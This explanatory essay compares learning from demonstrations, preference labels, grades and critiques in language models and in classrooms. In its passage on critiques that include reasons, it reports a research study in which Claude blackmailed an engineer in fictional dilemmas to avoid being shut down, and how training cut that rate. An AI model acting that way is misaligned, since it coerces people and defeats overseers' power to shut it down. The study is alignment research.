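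Even when the pair is well chosen, a choice between two options doesn't include the reason for it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the small classes mattered and the alphabetical order of the names didn't. A standard preference model lacks this common sense and treats every difference between the options as a possible cause. The researchers therefore had a program list the likely reasons behind each choice in plain words, and let people correct the list. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these corrections, which bring a choice close to a critique, improved predictions of the participants' other choices.

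### Most of a demonstration is wording

The information in a demonstration is its surprise under the current model, −log₂ π(y | x). This is the SFT loss, which uses natural logarithms, divided by 0.69 to convert it to bits. When the model gives the token "44" a probability of 0.2, that token carries 2.3 bits. Thinking Machines puts the average at around 1 bit per token, so a 200-word demonstration of about 270 tokens carries about 270 bits. At 0.16 bits each, about 1,700 preference labels would carry as much information.

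But most of those bits only specify which words the writer happened to use. Suppose the model considers 1,024 solutions to the ticket problem equally likely, and 256 of them are correct. A demonstration of one correct solution carries 10 bits. Two of those bits narrow the 1,024 solutions down to the 256 correct ones. The other eight pick out one wording, such as "a quarter of 44 is 11", from 256 that would have done equally well. The model's success rate is 1/4, so a verdict on one attempt carries 0.81 bits, as in the four-option question. The demonstration therefore carries 2 bits of information about the goal, compared with 0.81 for the verdict.

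A learner can get even the 2 bits only if it can identify what makes the solution correct, and SFT doesn't indicate this because it treats every token alike. But when developers want a model to adopt a certain tone or layout, the wording is part of what it should learn.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, suggest that this is why RL can work with such small changes to a model. Over many attempts, the features that affect success correlate with the score, and the rest average out. In SFT, the model has to learn useful and incidental features together. The researchers tested the idea by letting a model with 7 billion weights change only through 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes). On school maths problems, RL raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while SFT reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%.

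The 26 bytes probably brought out an ability the model already had rather than teaching it arithmetic. Morris and colleagues note that models of this family may have seen similar problems in pre-training. They also cite another team's starting score of 88% for the same model on the same test, so some of their 15-point gain may reflect how they ran the test. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a few bits about the goal can change performance more than many bits about the text.

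*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reaches a similar view from a different puzzle. If bits per token were what mattered, repeated SFT on a model's own successful answers should easily beat RL, but in practice it does worse. The essay argues that this is because all of RL's bits concern the task. That goes a little too far, since an attempt can also fail because of a formatting slip, as the essay mentions. The essay also acknowledges that RL does provide few bits, so it can improve a model that is already close to succeeding but couldn't teach one English from scratch.

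### Every kind of feedback as a choice

So far, each signal has needed its own calculation. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a single framework for all of them. They treat any feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to choose what is better. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all the options c′

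Here r(c) is the quality of the behaviour that option c represents, and β is how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random and carries no information. With two options and β = 1, the formula is again the Bradley-Terry model. The learner works backwards from the choice to the goals that would make it likely.

| Feedback | Options the person chose from | What the choice suggests |
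|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Two answers | The chosen one is better than the other |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have shown | The one shown is better than all the rest |
| Switching a robot off | Stopping it or letting it continue | Stopping was better |
| Instruction in words | Everything the person could have said | Behaviour that fits these words is better than behaviour that fits the alternatives |

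Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person chooses a path around the rug over a path across it, the choice shows that the robot should avoid the rug. But both paths end at the same place, so the choice reveals nothing about the destination. Demonstrating the path around the rug implies that the person prefers it to every other path, including those that end elsewhere, so it reveals the destination too. The comparison rules out half of the possible goals, and the demonstration rules out more.

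Feedback can carry more information when there are more options, but only if the person really chose among them. A demonstrator shows the best answer they can produce, which may be much worse than the best possible one. The learner also has to guess what the demonstrator's options were, whereas with a preference label it can see both options.

Which kind is most informative also depends on what the learner already knows. The framework's rule is to request the feedback whose outcome is hardest to predict now but would be easy to predict if the goal were known. This means subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the goal were known from the current uncertainty, as in the calculation that reduced the noisy label to 0.16 bits. When Jeon and colleagues applied the rule in simulation, demonstrations were best at first, when the learner knew little about the goal, and comparisons were best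 later, for fine-tuning. Developers of language models usually follow the same order, though the simulations support that practice only loosely because they didn't involve language models. Recent papers still use the framework. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it to describe six kinds of feedback, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

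Critiques are the hardest to measure, because a sentence has no score of its own. The learner first has to work out which behaviours fit the words, a step that Jeon and colleagues call grounding. Suppose a model is considering 64 equally likely ways to repair its ticket answer. "Check your percentages" might rule out half of them, and so carry 1 bit of information. "Take the 25% off £44" might leave only two, and so carry 5 bits. Omissions can also carry information, since a critique that mentions only the second step suggests that the first was fine.

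A model that can't connect the sentence to the step it describes gets none of these bits, however surprising the words are. Song and colleagues place critiques between one-bit labels and full demonstrations. They add that a model can earn high scores across several attempts while learning to ignore the critique.

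## When does showing the right answer teach best?

In the simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations worked best while the learner knew little, and comparisons worked best later. Education researchers had found a similar pattern in pupils decades earlier. Their explanation involves the limits of human memory, so it may not carry over to models.

### Worked examples in algebra

John Sweller and Graham Cooper's 1985 paper on learning algebra is the first well-known study of worked examples. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, they drew on two older ideas. Research on chess had suggested that expertise depends on schemas, remembered patterns that let someone recognise a type of problem and know how to solve it. Research on puzzles and discovery learning had suggested that searching for a solution slows down learning these patterns. So Sweller and Cooper gave some students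 solved problems to study instead of problems to solve. Those students finished sooner, then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, but they had no such advantage on problems with a different structure.

Sweller later explained the result with cognitive load theory. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, has room for only a few things. A beginner trying the ticket problem has to keep track of the £40, both percentages, the goal and whatever they have already tried. That leaves little room to notice that the second percentage applies to the new price. With a worked example, the pupil doesn't have to search for a solution and can concentrate on why each step follows from the last.

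In a typical experiment, described in The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples*, one group alternates between studying examples and solving problems, another only solves problems, and then both take a test. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) screened 8,033 abstracts for *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* and found 55 studies good enough to include. The average effect size was 0.48. Correct examples alone worked better than sets that included incorrect ones.

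### What changes as pupils improve

Worked examples can stop helping as learners gain knowledge. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, explains that support that keeps beginners from being overloaded may not help more knowledgeable learners, and may even hold them back. A pupil who already knows how to chain percentages gains little from reading someone else's solution, and comparing it with their own method takes up working memory.

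The main meta-analysis of this effect, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, covers 60 studies, 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 learners, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. Beginners learned more with more help, and learners with more prior knowledge learned more with less, so the advantage reverses, at least on average. But Barbieri and colleagues found a medium effect both when examples introduced a skill and when pupils used them to practise it, so examples seem to stay useful for some time after the first lesson.

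Teachers can manage the change by fading. A pupil would first study the full solution to the ticket problem. The second problem would show every step except the last subtraction, the third would give only the new price, and the fourth would give no help.

For models, this suggests that demonstrations help most at the start of post-training and later add little or do harm, so practice with feedback should replace them. Information theory supports much the same prediction without any assumptions about memory, because pass-or-fail verdicts carry little information when the learner nearly always fails.

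### A model trained without demonstrations

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, trained R1-Zero by RL alone, without the initial demonstration stage. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them for a correct result and the right format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers skipped demonstrations because they suspected that human solutions would limit the model, since people often leave out their checking and second thoughts when they write out a solution.

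R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The lab therefore started training the next model, R1, on a few thousand demonstrations, some of which were tidied-up answers from R1-Zero. It then alternated between the two kinds of training. The table gives scores in per cent at each stage. CNMO is a Chinese maths competition, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

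| Model | Latest training | AIME | CNMO | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| R1, stage 1 | A few thousand demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, stage 2 | RL | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| R1, stage 3 | About 800,000 demonstrations | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1, final | RL | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

The first two stages of R1 look a lot like the classroom pattern. Training on a few thousand examples gave the model most of its AIME score, and practice then added 15 points. But R1-Zero, which trained without examples, reached almost the same AIME score as the finished R1 and scored 9 points higher on CNMO. The early demonstrations most clearly improved how well the model followed instructions.

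Stage 3 doesn't fit the prediction, because demonstrations helped a model that was already good at maths. However, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that about 600,000 of these demonstrations were correct solutions the model itself had written after its first round of RL. Imitating your own correct solutions is arguably closer to practice than to studying a teacher's.

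The idea that a few demonstrations mostly teach a style of answering is older than R1. In 2023, LIMA's developers trained the model on only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no RL, and got a capable chatbot. They argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that SFT teaches it which style to use.

### A different reason to start with examples

A model has no human-style working memory to overload, and SFT doesn't require it to search for an answer, which could interfere with learning. If demonstrations still work best at the start, there must be another reason.

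The likeliest cause is that RL needs at least one successful attempt at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 15%, that is 93%. At p = 0.1%, it is 1.6%, so the model would learn nothing from about 98 problems in 100. A few demonstrations can raise p from around 0.1% to around 15%.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with Meta's Llama 3.2. Every run that applied RL without SFT first failed, because the model's answers were so long and rambling that the scoring program couldn't find a result. R1-Zero avoided this because its base model was hardly a beginner. Its pre-training text included a lot of maths and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

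Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that the weakest models gained the least from demonstrations. If overload were the cause, they should have gained the most. The study trained four sizes of the same model on 20,480 maths solutions with long written reasoning. The largest, with 14 billion weights, improved at maths, coding and science. The smallest, with 1.7 billion, copied the length of the solutions but barely improved on any test and got worse on some.

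This result only partly tests expertise reversal, which concerns whether examples beat practice at each level of skill. Ren and colleagues compared demonstrations with practice only on the 14-billion-parameter model, where demonstrations did better on all five reasoning tests for the same number of updates. A small model also differs from a novice pupil because it may lack the capacity to learn the method at all. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that demonstrations mainly help weak models.

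### Does imitation only teach the model to memorise?

Sweller and Cooper's students improved only on problems with a familiar structure. Chu and colleagues reported a similar but more severe limit in models, which they tested on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions explained the new values. In the second, the model learned to navigate city streets using directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right".

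All the models began with some SFT, then received either more SFT or RL, with equal computing power. The scores below are percentages on the changed versions.

| Change from training | Before | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values (text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New direction words (text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New card colour (images) | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities (images) | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

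More demonstrations made the model worse on every changed version, and RL made it better. But RL's gain on new card values was small, and the model had more than a score to learn from, because after a wrong answer it got a text message from the checker and could try again. With one check per problem, RL's gain was about half a point; with ten, it was 6 points.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reran the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They suspected that the models had learned to ignore the instructions, which never changed during training. To check, they gave a model new names for the four moves but still scored it by the old names. It succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 0% when scored by the new names. So it could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the new names.

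When Lin and colleagues changed the names of the moves from one demonstration to the next, success with unfamiliar names rose from 0% to between 84% and 92%. This didn't help with harder puzzles, and the model solved 9% of those on a bigger grid with two boxes. When the demonstrations also contained written reasoning, it solved 40%, while a model trained with RL solved 10%. In the card game with the new values, training on varied demonstrations with reasoning reached 89% and RL reached 80%.

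These comparisons make SFT look somewhat better than it is. The RL runs on Sokoban went badly, and one of the two models solved only 43% of the puzzles it had trained on. The demonstrations with reasoning also came from a model that had already learned each task through RL.

The number of examples matters too. In many comparisons, RL trains on several attempts per question while SFT trains on one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a model on maths and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per question scored lower. With about 138,000 solutions, as many as the RL run had produced, SFT did as well as RL, and with a good mixture of sources it did better.

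The best mixture took 90% of its solutions from a model already trained with RL and 10% from a larger model. Solutions close to what the learner might have written seem to transfer better than those of a stronger teacher. This is also part of the case for on-policy distillation. About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers, yet adding them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many still contained correct steps. Including incorrect examples made worked examples less effective for pupils, so models and pupils may differ here.

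Short training can also hide the benefit of demonstrations. When Ren and colleagues trained a model on their maths solutions for one pass, it improved little outside maths and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on a graduate-level science test had risen from 44% to 63%, and its coding score from 38% to 55%.

Some researchers still accept that RL transfers better. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, looks for the cause in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the demonstrations. This is compatible with the rebuttals. Models do learn narrow habits from narrow demonstrations, and Chu and colleagues found that RL couldn't fix a model after too much of this training. But the problem seems to be mostly the choice of examples, not imitation itself. RL produces its own varied examples,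 whereas someone has to supply them for SFT. How to split a fixed budget between demonstrations and preference labels is a separate question that depends on what each costs.

### Demonstrations that include reasons

Teachers sometimes add self-explanation prompts to worked examples, such as "Why is the 25% taken off £44?" In theory, a pupil who can answer should cope better with new problems. In a 2003 study by Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill, pupils who got such prompts along with faded examples did cope better. But Barbieri and colleagues found that examples had a smaller effect with prompts than without. LearnLab's *Worked examples* also lists two papers in which Schworm and Renkl report that ready-made explanations make learners explain less to themselves.

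Classroom research therefore gives no firm prediction about adding reasons to a demonstration. The drawback that Schworm and Renkl describe may not apply to models, because SFT has no separate step where the model explains the example to itself. If the demonstration includes reasons, the model has to predict them word by word.

Ren and colleagues trained models on the same maths questions and final solutions, with and without the long reasoning that came before the solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 66% on AIME when trained with the reasoning and 17% without it. On the science test, the scores were 63% and 48%. The reasoning also taught the model to think at length before answering, which itself helps, so the gain doesn't show that the model understood more. Training with the reasoning also made all three models tested more willing to answer harmful requests, and the increase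 was much smaller without it.

That reasoning consisted mostly of trying a step, checking it and going back. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fuller kind of reasoning, which explains why one action is better than another. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

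The researchers first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI did the right thing. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When they trained it on new responses in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. A larger set of about 85 million tokens brought the rate down to about 1%.

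A much smaller set, of 3 million tokens, did equally well without resembling the test. It consisted of conversations in which Claude gave considered advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit for misbehaviour in other situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on this audit, while training on cases like the test brought no real improvement. Sweller and Cooper's students showed the same limited transfer after studying plain examples, but training on advice seems to have avoided it.

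Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which states how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

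It's less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, even though the drafts also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, so a demonstration can discuss ethics at length and still teach very little. The rewritten responses may have worked because they gave better reasons or because they were better in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

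## What can a learner get from grades and rankings alone?

A grade or a ranking doesn't give a learner something to study, as a worked example does, or at least a hint about what to change, as a critique does. Classroom studies suggest that learners get less from grades and rankings than from comments. Yet rankings turned out to be one of the most effective ways to train a chatbot, and most developers still rely on them.

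### Grades, comments or both

Opponents of grading often cite an experiment by Ruth Butler. In *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (1988), she randomly assigned 12 classes of fifth- and sixth-graders to get grades, comments or both. She analysed results for 132 pupils, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom quarter. In one task, pupils built words from a set of letters and scored one point for a short word and two for a long one. The other tested inventiveness, for example by asking for unusual uses of things.

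Pupils worked in three sessions and got feedback on their work from each of the first two just before the next one. Each comment was a single sentence telling the child that they had found quite a few correct words and might try for, say, more long ones. The grades ran from 40 to 99 on a bell curve, and the experimenters told pupils that a grade showed how they compared with their classmates. Before the last session, the experimenters told pupils that nobody would evaluate the new work.

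These are the average scores on the word task:

| Feedback | Pupils | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | High achievers | 18.8 | 25.4 | 24.3 |
| Comments | Low achievers | 10.1 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Grades | High achievers | 19.6 | 25.0 | 16.5 |
| Grades | Low achievers | 9.9 | 12.5 | 8.6 |
| Both | High achievers | 19.6 | 16.8 | 11.8 |
| Both | Low achievers | 9.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

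The second session used a slightly different puzzle, so the fairest comparison is between the first and third. Scores rose by about 30% with comments, but fell by about 15% with grades and by 40% with both.

Pupils given both grades and comments got the same kind of comments as the comments group but didn't use them, so a lack of information can't explain why they did so badly. In the comments group, 87% of the pupils whose comment suggested finding more short words went on to find more of them, while only 27% found more long ones. In the group with both, the suggestion made little difference: 35% of the pupils told they could find more long words found more, compared with 25% of those whose comment was about short words. Only 45% of this group could later recall any part of a comment. Their interest in the tasks had also dropped, to about 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.5 in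 the comments group.

Butler attributes her result to grades drawing pupils' attention away from the task and toward their standing among classmates. A model has no such standing to protect, so her result gives no reason to expect harm from adding a score to a critique.

The education researcher Thomas Guskey (2019), in *Grades Versus Comments*, points out that the grades in Butler's experiment measured rank in class, not what pupils had learned. Grades tied to clear learning goals might have worked differently. He also notes that Butler didn't analyse the middle half of each class, and argues that grades harmed only the low achievers. That fits the second session's word task, on which high achievers did about as well with grades as with comments. By the third session, though, high achievers with grades had fallen behind too, and their interest had dropped as much as anyone's.

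The experiment has other weaknesses. Butler assigned whole classes, four to each kind of feedback, but analyzed the pupils as if they were independent, so a few unusual classes could have strongly influenced the results. She had no group without feedback. And the third session came only three hours after the second, so the scores may reflect effort more than learning.

Other studies disagree about combining grades with comments. *Grade Expectations* (Koenka, 2015) followed 161 pupils at a girls' school and found that when they received both, their intrinsic motivation rose but their confidence fell. Guskey's longer article in Kappan, an education magazine, describes a 1958 experiment in which Ellis Page had 74 teachers grade a test and add a stock comment, a personal comment or nothing. On the next test, pupils who had received stock comments did better than those who had received only a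 grade, and those with personal comments did better still. A stock comment such as "Good work. Keep at it" adds no information to the grade, so it presumably worked by encouraging pupils.

The broadest evidence comes from *A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021), which reports four meta-analyses of studies in primary and secondary schools. Pupils who received grades achieved more than pupils who received no feedback but less than pupils who received comments. The graded pupils also had worse motivation than either of the other groups.

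Grades raised achievement but lowered motivation. Pupils may have learned something from seeing where they stood, or they may have worked harder for the grade while enjoying the work less. Comments did better than grades on both achievement and motivation, so part of their advantage may have come from motivation and may not carry over to models.

### What comparing adds

Unlike a grade, a preference label comes with two answers to compare. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 336 tests from 57 experiments on whether pupils learn more from examples when they compare them. It found an average effect size of 0.50 in favour of comparison over alternatives that included studying the same cases one at a time, studying a single case and ordinary teaching.

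In one of these experiments, seventh-graders saw two ways of solving the same equation side by side. They had to explain why both gave the same answer and why one was better. In another, four-year-olds learned the made-up word "blicket" from either one hat or two. Children who had seen two hats were more likely to apply the word to a sombrero than to an igloo, which looked similar but wasn't a hat.

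This only partly supports preference labels. The pupils did the comparing themselves and often had to explain what they saw, while a label gives only the result of someone else's comparison. Pupils also learned more when the task asked for similarities and when they got the underlying principle afterwards, whereas a preference label marks a difference and includes no principle.

Comparing may also make the judges more reliable. The psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested in 1927 that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they judge one alone. Exam researchers have applied this idea to essays in a method called comparative judgement. Teachers pick the better essay from each of many pairs, and a statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, turns their choices into a score for each essay. In a study of writing by 349 Year 6 pupils in England, reported in the teachers'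 magazine Tes, teachers' grades matched a senior moderator's 70% of the time with the official marking criteria and 88% with comparative judgement.

Comparative judgement combines many decisions about each essay, while a mark usually comes from one person. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher separated the effect of comparing essays from the effect of combining many decisions. They took marks that 17 examiners had each given to the same 150 essays and turned them into artificial comparisons, in which the essay with the higher mark won. The resulting scores predicted pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as scores from real comparisons did. *Marking reliability studies 2017*, by Holmes, Black and Morin for the exams regulator Ofqual, found that individual examiners agreed no more closely with the principal examiner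 when they ranked history answers than when they marked them.

Reliability depends mostly on the number of judgements. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, measured how much of the variation in scores reflected real differences between essays. The share was 0.38 with four comparisons per essay, 0.75 with ten and 0.87 with about nineteen. Three quick marks per essay reached 0.84 in about half the time that ten comparisons took, though the two methods required different measures of reliability.

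Preference training also has to combine judgements, and since most answers get only one or a few labels, it has to do so across different but similar answers. If labellers often prefer the clearer of two explanations, the reward model can learn to score clarity highly even though each label is unreliable.

### From InstructGPT to current practice

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used demonstrations and rankings to train GPT-3, which could continue almost any text but often failed to do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A reward model trained on these rankings supplied the scores for RL, a method known as reinforcement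 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The result was InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest version 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had trained only on the demonstrations, so the rankings added a lot. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rankings, because the small model had also trained on demonstrations and GPT-3 had no training in following instructions.

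This test measured how well the model pleased the contractors, which was also what it was trained to do. But a separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much. On tasks where the answer should use only what was in the prompt, InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3, 21% of the time compared with 41%.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most developers still rely heavily on RLHF with pairwise comparisons, a form of ranking, but disclose few details. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they now usually repeat the RLHF stages, updating their preference data and reward models as they go. Some of the labels come from AI judges.

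Developers can also reuse other people's labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, takes its rewards from an existing public reward model and collects no new human labels for this stage. It runs this stage last to give the model being trained less time to exploit flaws in the reward.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, argues that preference training works well for shaping a model's taste but poorly for making its answers correct. When a program can check the answers, as in much of maths and coding, developers often skip preference labels and use right-or-wrong scores instead.

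### How weak labels can train a strong model

A single label carries at most one bit of information, but a reward model trained on thousands of them can score any number of new answers. InstructGPT's RL stage used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels. The reward model predicted the contractors' choices about 72% of the time, roughly as often as two contractors agreed. The reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, so Ouyang and colleagues penalized the model being trained for giving answers too unlike those of the model they had started with.

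The labels also usually concern the model's own answers. A label on two of its attempts at the ticket problem compares what the model does, including its mistakes, while a demonstration might mostly show steps it already gets right.

A model can also learn what to avoid from preference labels. Each label comes with a rejected answer whose probability training can lower directly, whereas the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss doesn't single out any particular bad answer.

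Finally, judging is often easier than producing. Many people can tell which of two jokes is funnier but couldn't write a better one. This means that a model can surpass the people who train it. Here is how, in a simplified case. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. It writes two answers, and a judge picks one. The choice only matters if exactly one answer is right, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If the judge then picks the right one with probability a, the chosen answer is right with probability

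p² + 2p(1 − p)a = p + (2a − 1) × p(1 − p)

Suppose a model answers correctly 25% of the time, and a judge compares two of its answers at a time. If the judge picks the right answer 80% of the time when only one is right, 36% of the chosen answers are right. If training then makes the model as accurate as the chosen answers, that share rises to 50% in a second round and 65% in a third. The judge never has to write a correct answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model instead learns to reproduce the demonstrator's answers, including any mistakes.

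Under the formula, a judge who chooses at random (a = 0.5) adds nothing, and no judge can help a model that never succeeds (p = 0). If a is below 0.5, for example because judges prefer flattering answers to correct ones, the model gets worse.

How much easier it is to judge an answer than to produce one depends on the task. Choosing the friendlier of two replies takes a moment, but deciding whether a ticket costs £33 or £34 takes about as much work as working out the price. This may partly explain why preference labels are better for teaching taste than correctness.

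### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, also does without RL. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the goal of RLHF, which is to get the highest average reward minus a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The model that strikes the best balance has a known form:

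π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is too expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to the same question, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels out. What remains is a loss that depends only on the two models:

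loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here y_w is the preferred answer (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser). Each fraction measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into the probability that the judge prefers y_w.

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training continues until the formula gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.9. The ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's must then have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If both answers have 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the preferred answer, and lower that of each token in the rejected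 one, by less than 6%. A larger β would require a smaller change, so it keeps the model closer to where it started.

The gradient steps are large when the model's implied rewards rank the rejected answer above the preferred one, and they shrink as the order becomes clearly right. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. What the two answers share tends to cancel, so the model learns mainly from their differences, whereas the pupils in the case-comparison experiments learned more when they looked for similarities. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two implied rewards, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor.

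DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new answers, yet with models of up to 6 billion weights it did at least as well as RL at summarising text and at answering single questions in a dialogue. The ability to score unlimited new answers therefore can't fully explain why preference labels work.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference training can work even when the preferred answer is weak, because the difference between two weak answers still shows which way to improve. It also cites earlier work in which models improved from pairs where both answers were wrong but one was closer to the truth. The two attempts at the ticket problem, which both end in £34, are such a pair. SFT on the better one would teach the model to make the same mistake, but a preference label could still teach it to prefer working step by step.

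### Does this contradict the classroom order?

The success of preference training need not contradict the classroom finding that feedback without reasons does poorly, because the two kinds of evidence measure different things. Classroom researchers usually compare different kinds of feedback on the same tasks, so they estimate how much each kind teaches. InstructGPT shows the effect of a whole training programme.

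Butler's pupils got two rounds of feedback, while InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts, with six or more pairs each, gave at least 198,000 partly overlapping labels. If a model learned 20 times as much from a critique as from a label, 5,000 critiques would be worth only 100,000 labels, so the InstructGPT labels would still train the better model.

Preference training is also easier than teaching a pupil in one respect. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as selecting the desired behaviour from what the model already knows and can do. Knowing which of two answers is better may be enough for that. A pupil who doesn't understand percentages has to learn something new, and a grade contains no explanation of percentages.

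InstructGPT is therefore consistent with the classroom order but doesn't confirm it, because Ouyang and colleagues trained no models on critiques for comparison. A model would contradict that order if it learned as much from labels as from critiques of the same answers, on problems it couldn't already solve.

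## Do models learn more from critiques than from scores?

In 2022, the year InstructGPT came out, other researchers trained a model on critiques. The gains were modest at first, but methods have improved a lot, and on some tasks models now learn far more from critiques than from scores.

### Training on the revised answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had InstructGPT summarise 100 Reddit posts, and they wrote a critique of each summary themselves. They then gave InstructGPT each post with its summary and critique, and it wrote 20 revisions. A program chose the revision closest in meaning to each critique, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those revisions. Human judges preferred the resulting model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The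 test used only 100 posts, so both figures have a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference could easily be chance.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with paid annotators and up to 5,000 posts. For each post, one annotator chose the better of two summaries, criticised a third and wrote an ideal one. This let them compare preference labels, critiques and demonstrations from the same people on the same posts.

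Judges compared each model's summaries with ones the annotators had written, which were better than the Reddit users' own. The model trained on revisions won 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on the annotators' summaries and 27.3% for the model trained on unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 2.4-point lead of critiques over demonstrations is about one standard error of the difference. With only 100 critiques, training on revisions worked no better than training on unrevised summaries.

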